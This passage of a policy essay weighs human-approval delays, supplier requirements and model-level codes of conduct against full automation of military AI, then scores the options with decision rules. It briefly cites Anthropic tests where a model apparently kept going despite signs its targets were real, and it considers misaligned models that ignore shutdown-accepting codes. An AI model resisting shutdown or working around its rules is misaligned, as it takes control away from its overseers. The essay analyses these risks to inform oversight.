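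A defender need not choose between full speed and none, because it can limit automation or deploy it in stages. It is less clear whether these options still work when seconds count. In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems for which any delay is unworkable would be exempt.

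ARI bases the figure on research into how quickly people grasp a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. People given less than about three seconds understand almost nothing, and their understanding improves noticeably up to about seven. Five seconds is near the bottom of this useful range, and ARI's account of the Patriot accidents suggests it may be too low. The operator who shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, and ARI says the difference between automatic and manual control is meaningless at such speeds.

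A delay of five seconds would often do little harm. If a worm spread as fast as Slammer, the number of infected machines would grow by about half in five seconds, compared with 130-fold in a minute. But an operator who had to approve 100 shots one at a time, at five seconds each, would need more than eight minutes. The proposal avoids this problem by exempting urgent defences, so it doesn't change the hardest cases of fast attack.

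Danzig thinks keeping people in the loop brings "little and declining benefit". ARI partly agrees, since it regards time as necessary but not sufficient. ARI would also require suppliers to prove a system's reliability before they win a contract, and to state where its training data are weak and which uses are unsuitable. These requirements would slow adoption, which conflicts with Hegseth's 30-day target, but they would not slow the system's response to an attack.

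Another approach is to build the limits into the model. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). The draft requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A model that reliably followed such a code would have had reason to stop in Anthropic's tests once it saw signs that its targets were real.

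Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows how reliably a model would follow it. A misaligned model might also ignore the code, so a defender would want some limits outside the model, such as restricted network access. Stopping when instructions are unclear is also not always safe in defence, because it may let a missile through.

The Pentagon's contracts suggest that a military can adopt AI quickly and still accept limits on its use. The Decoder reports that the Trump administration shut Anthropic out of government systems after the company insisted on restricting the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Soon afterwards, OpenAI agreed to run its models on classified networks. OpenAI cites similar limits, but relies on contractual and technical safeguards to enforce them. The agreement does not show how well those safeguards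 work in practice.

The premise is therefore false as a general claim. It may hold for particular tasks, such as hitting a missile while its motors are still burning, where even a short delay can make the attempt fail.

### Which rules support the claim?

Full automation is the option in the tables closest to Hegseth's ranking, which accepts imperfect alignment for the sake of speed but doesn't exactly match any of the options. The table below shows when each rule supports full automation, using q = 0.3 for expected value and the same 12 futures as before for robust decision-making.

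| Rule | Rival's conduct is fixed | Full automation leads the rival to automate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Table 1: if p is below about 0.11%. Table 2: if p is below about 32% | Table 1, at p = 0.1%: only if r is below about 0.007%. Table 2, at p = 0.1%: if r is below about 30% |
| Maximin | Neither table | Neither table |
| Minimax regret | Table 2 only | Neither table, if the rival's fault costs 8,000 |
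| Robust decision-making | Table 2, with a limit of 1,000 on expected loss | Table 2, in 9 of 12 futures if r is 5% |

Minimax regret now favours human approval over automation, because human approval would avoid the whole loss from the rival's fault. A defender who automates and then suffers that fault has a regret of 8,000, while the largest regret under human approval is 7,990. The rule does not account for how likely the fault is, so this reversal is no better founded than the original choice.

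Expected value and robust decision-making give the claim its best support, but only if a fast attack would be ruinous, as in Table 2, or p is very low. Neither condition holds for military AI in general, so an official who relied on the claim for a particular system would have to show that one of them held in that case.

A strong precautionary principle cannot support the claim, because it forbids full automation in both tables. A defender using maximin could reach Hegseth's conclusion only by leaving the catastrophic fault out of the table.
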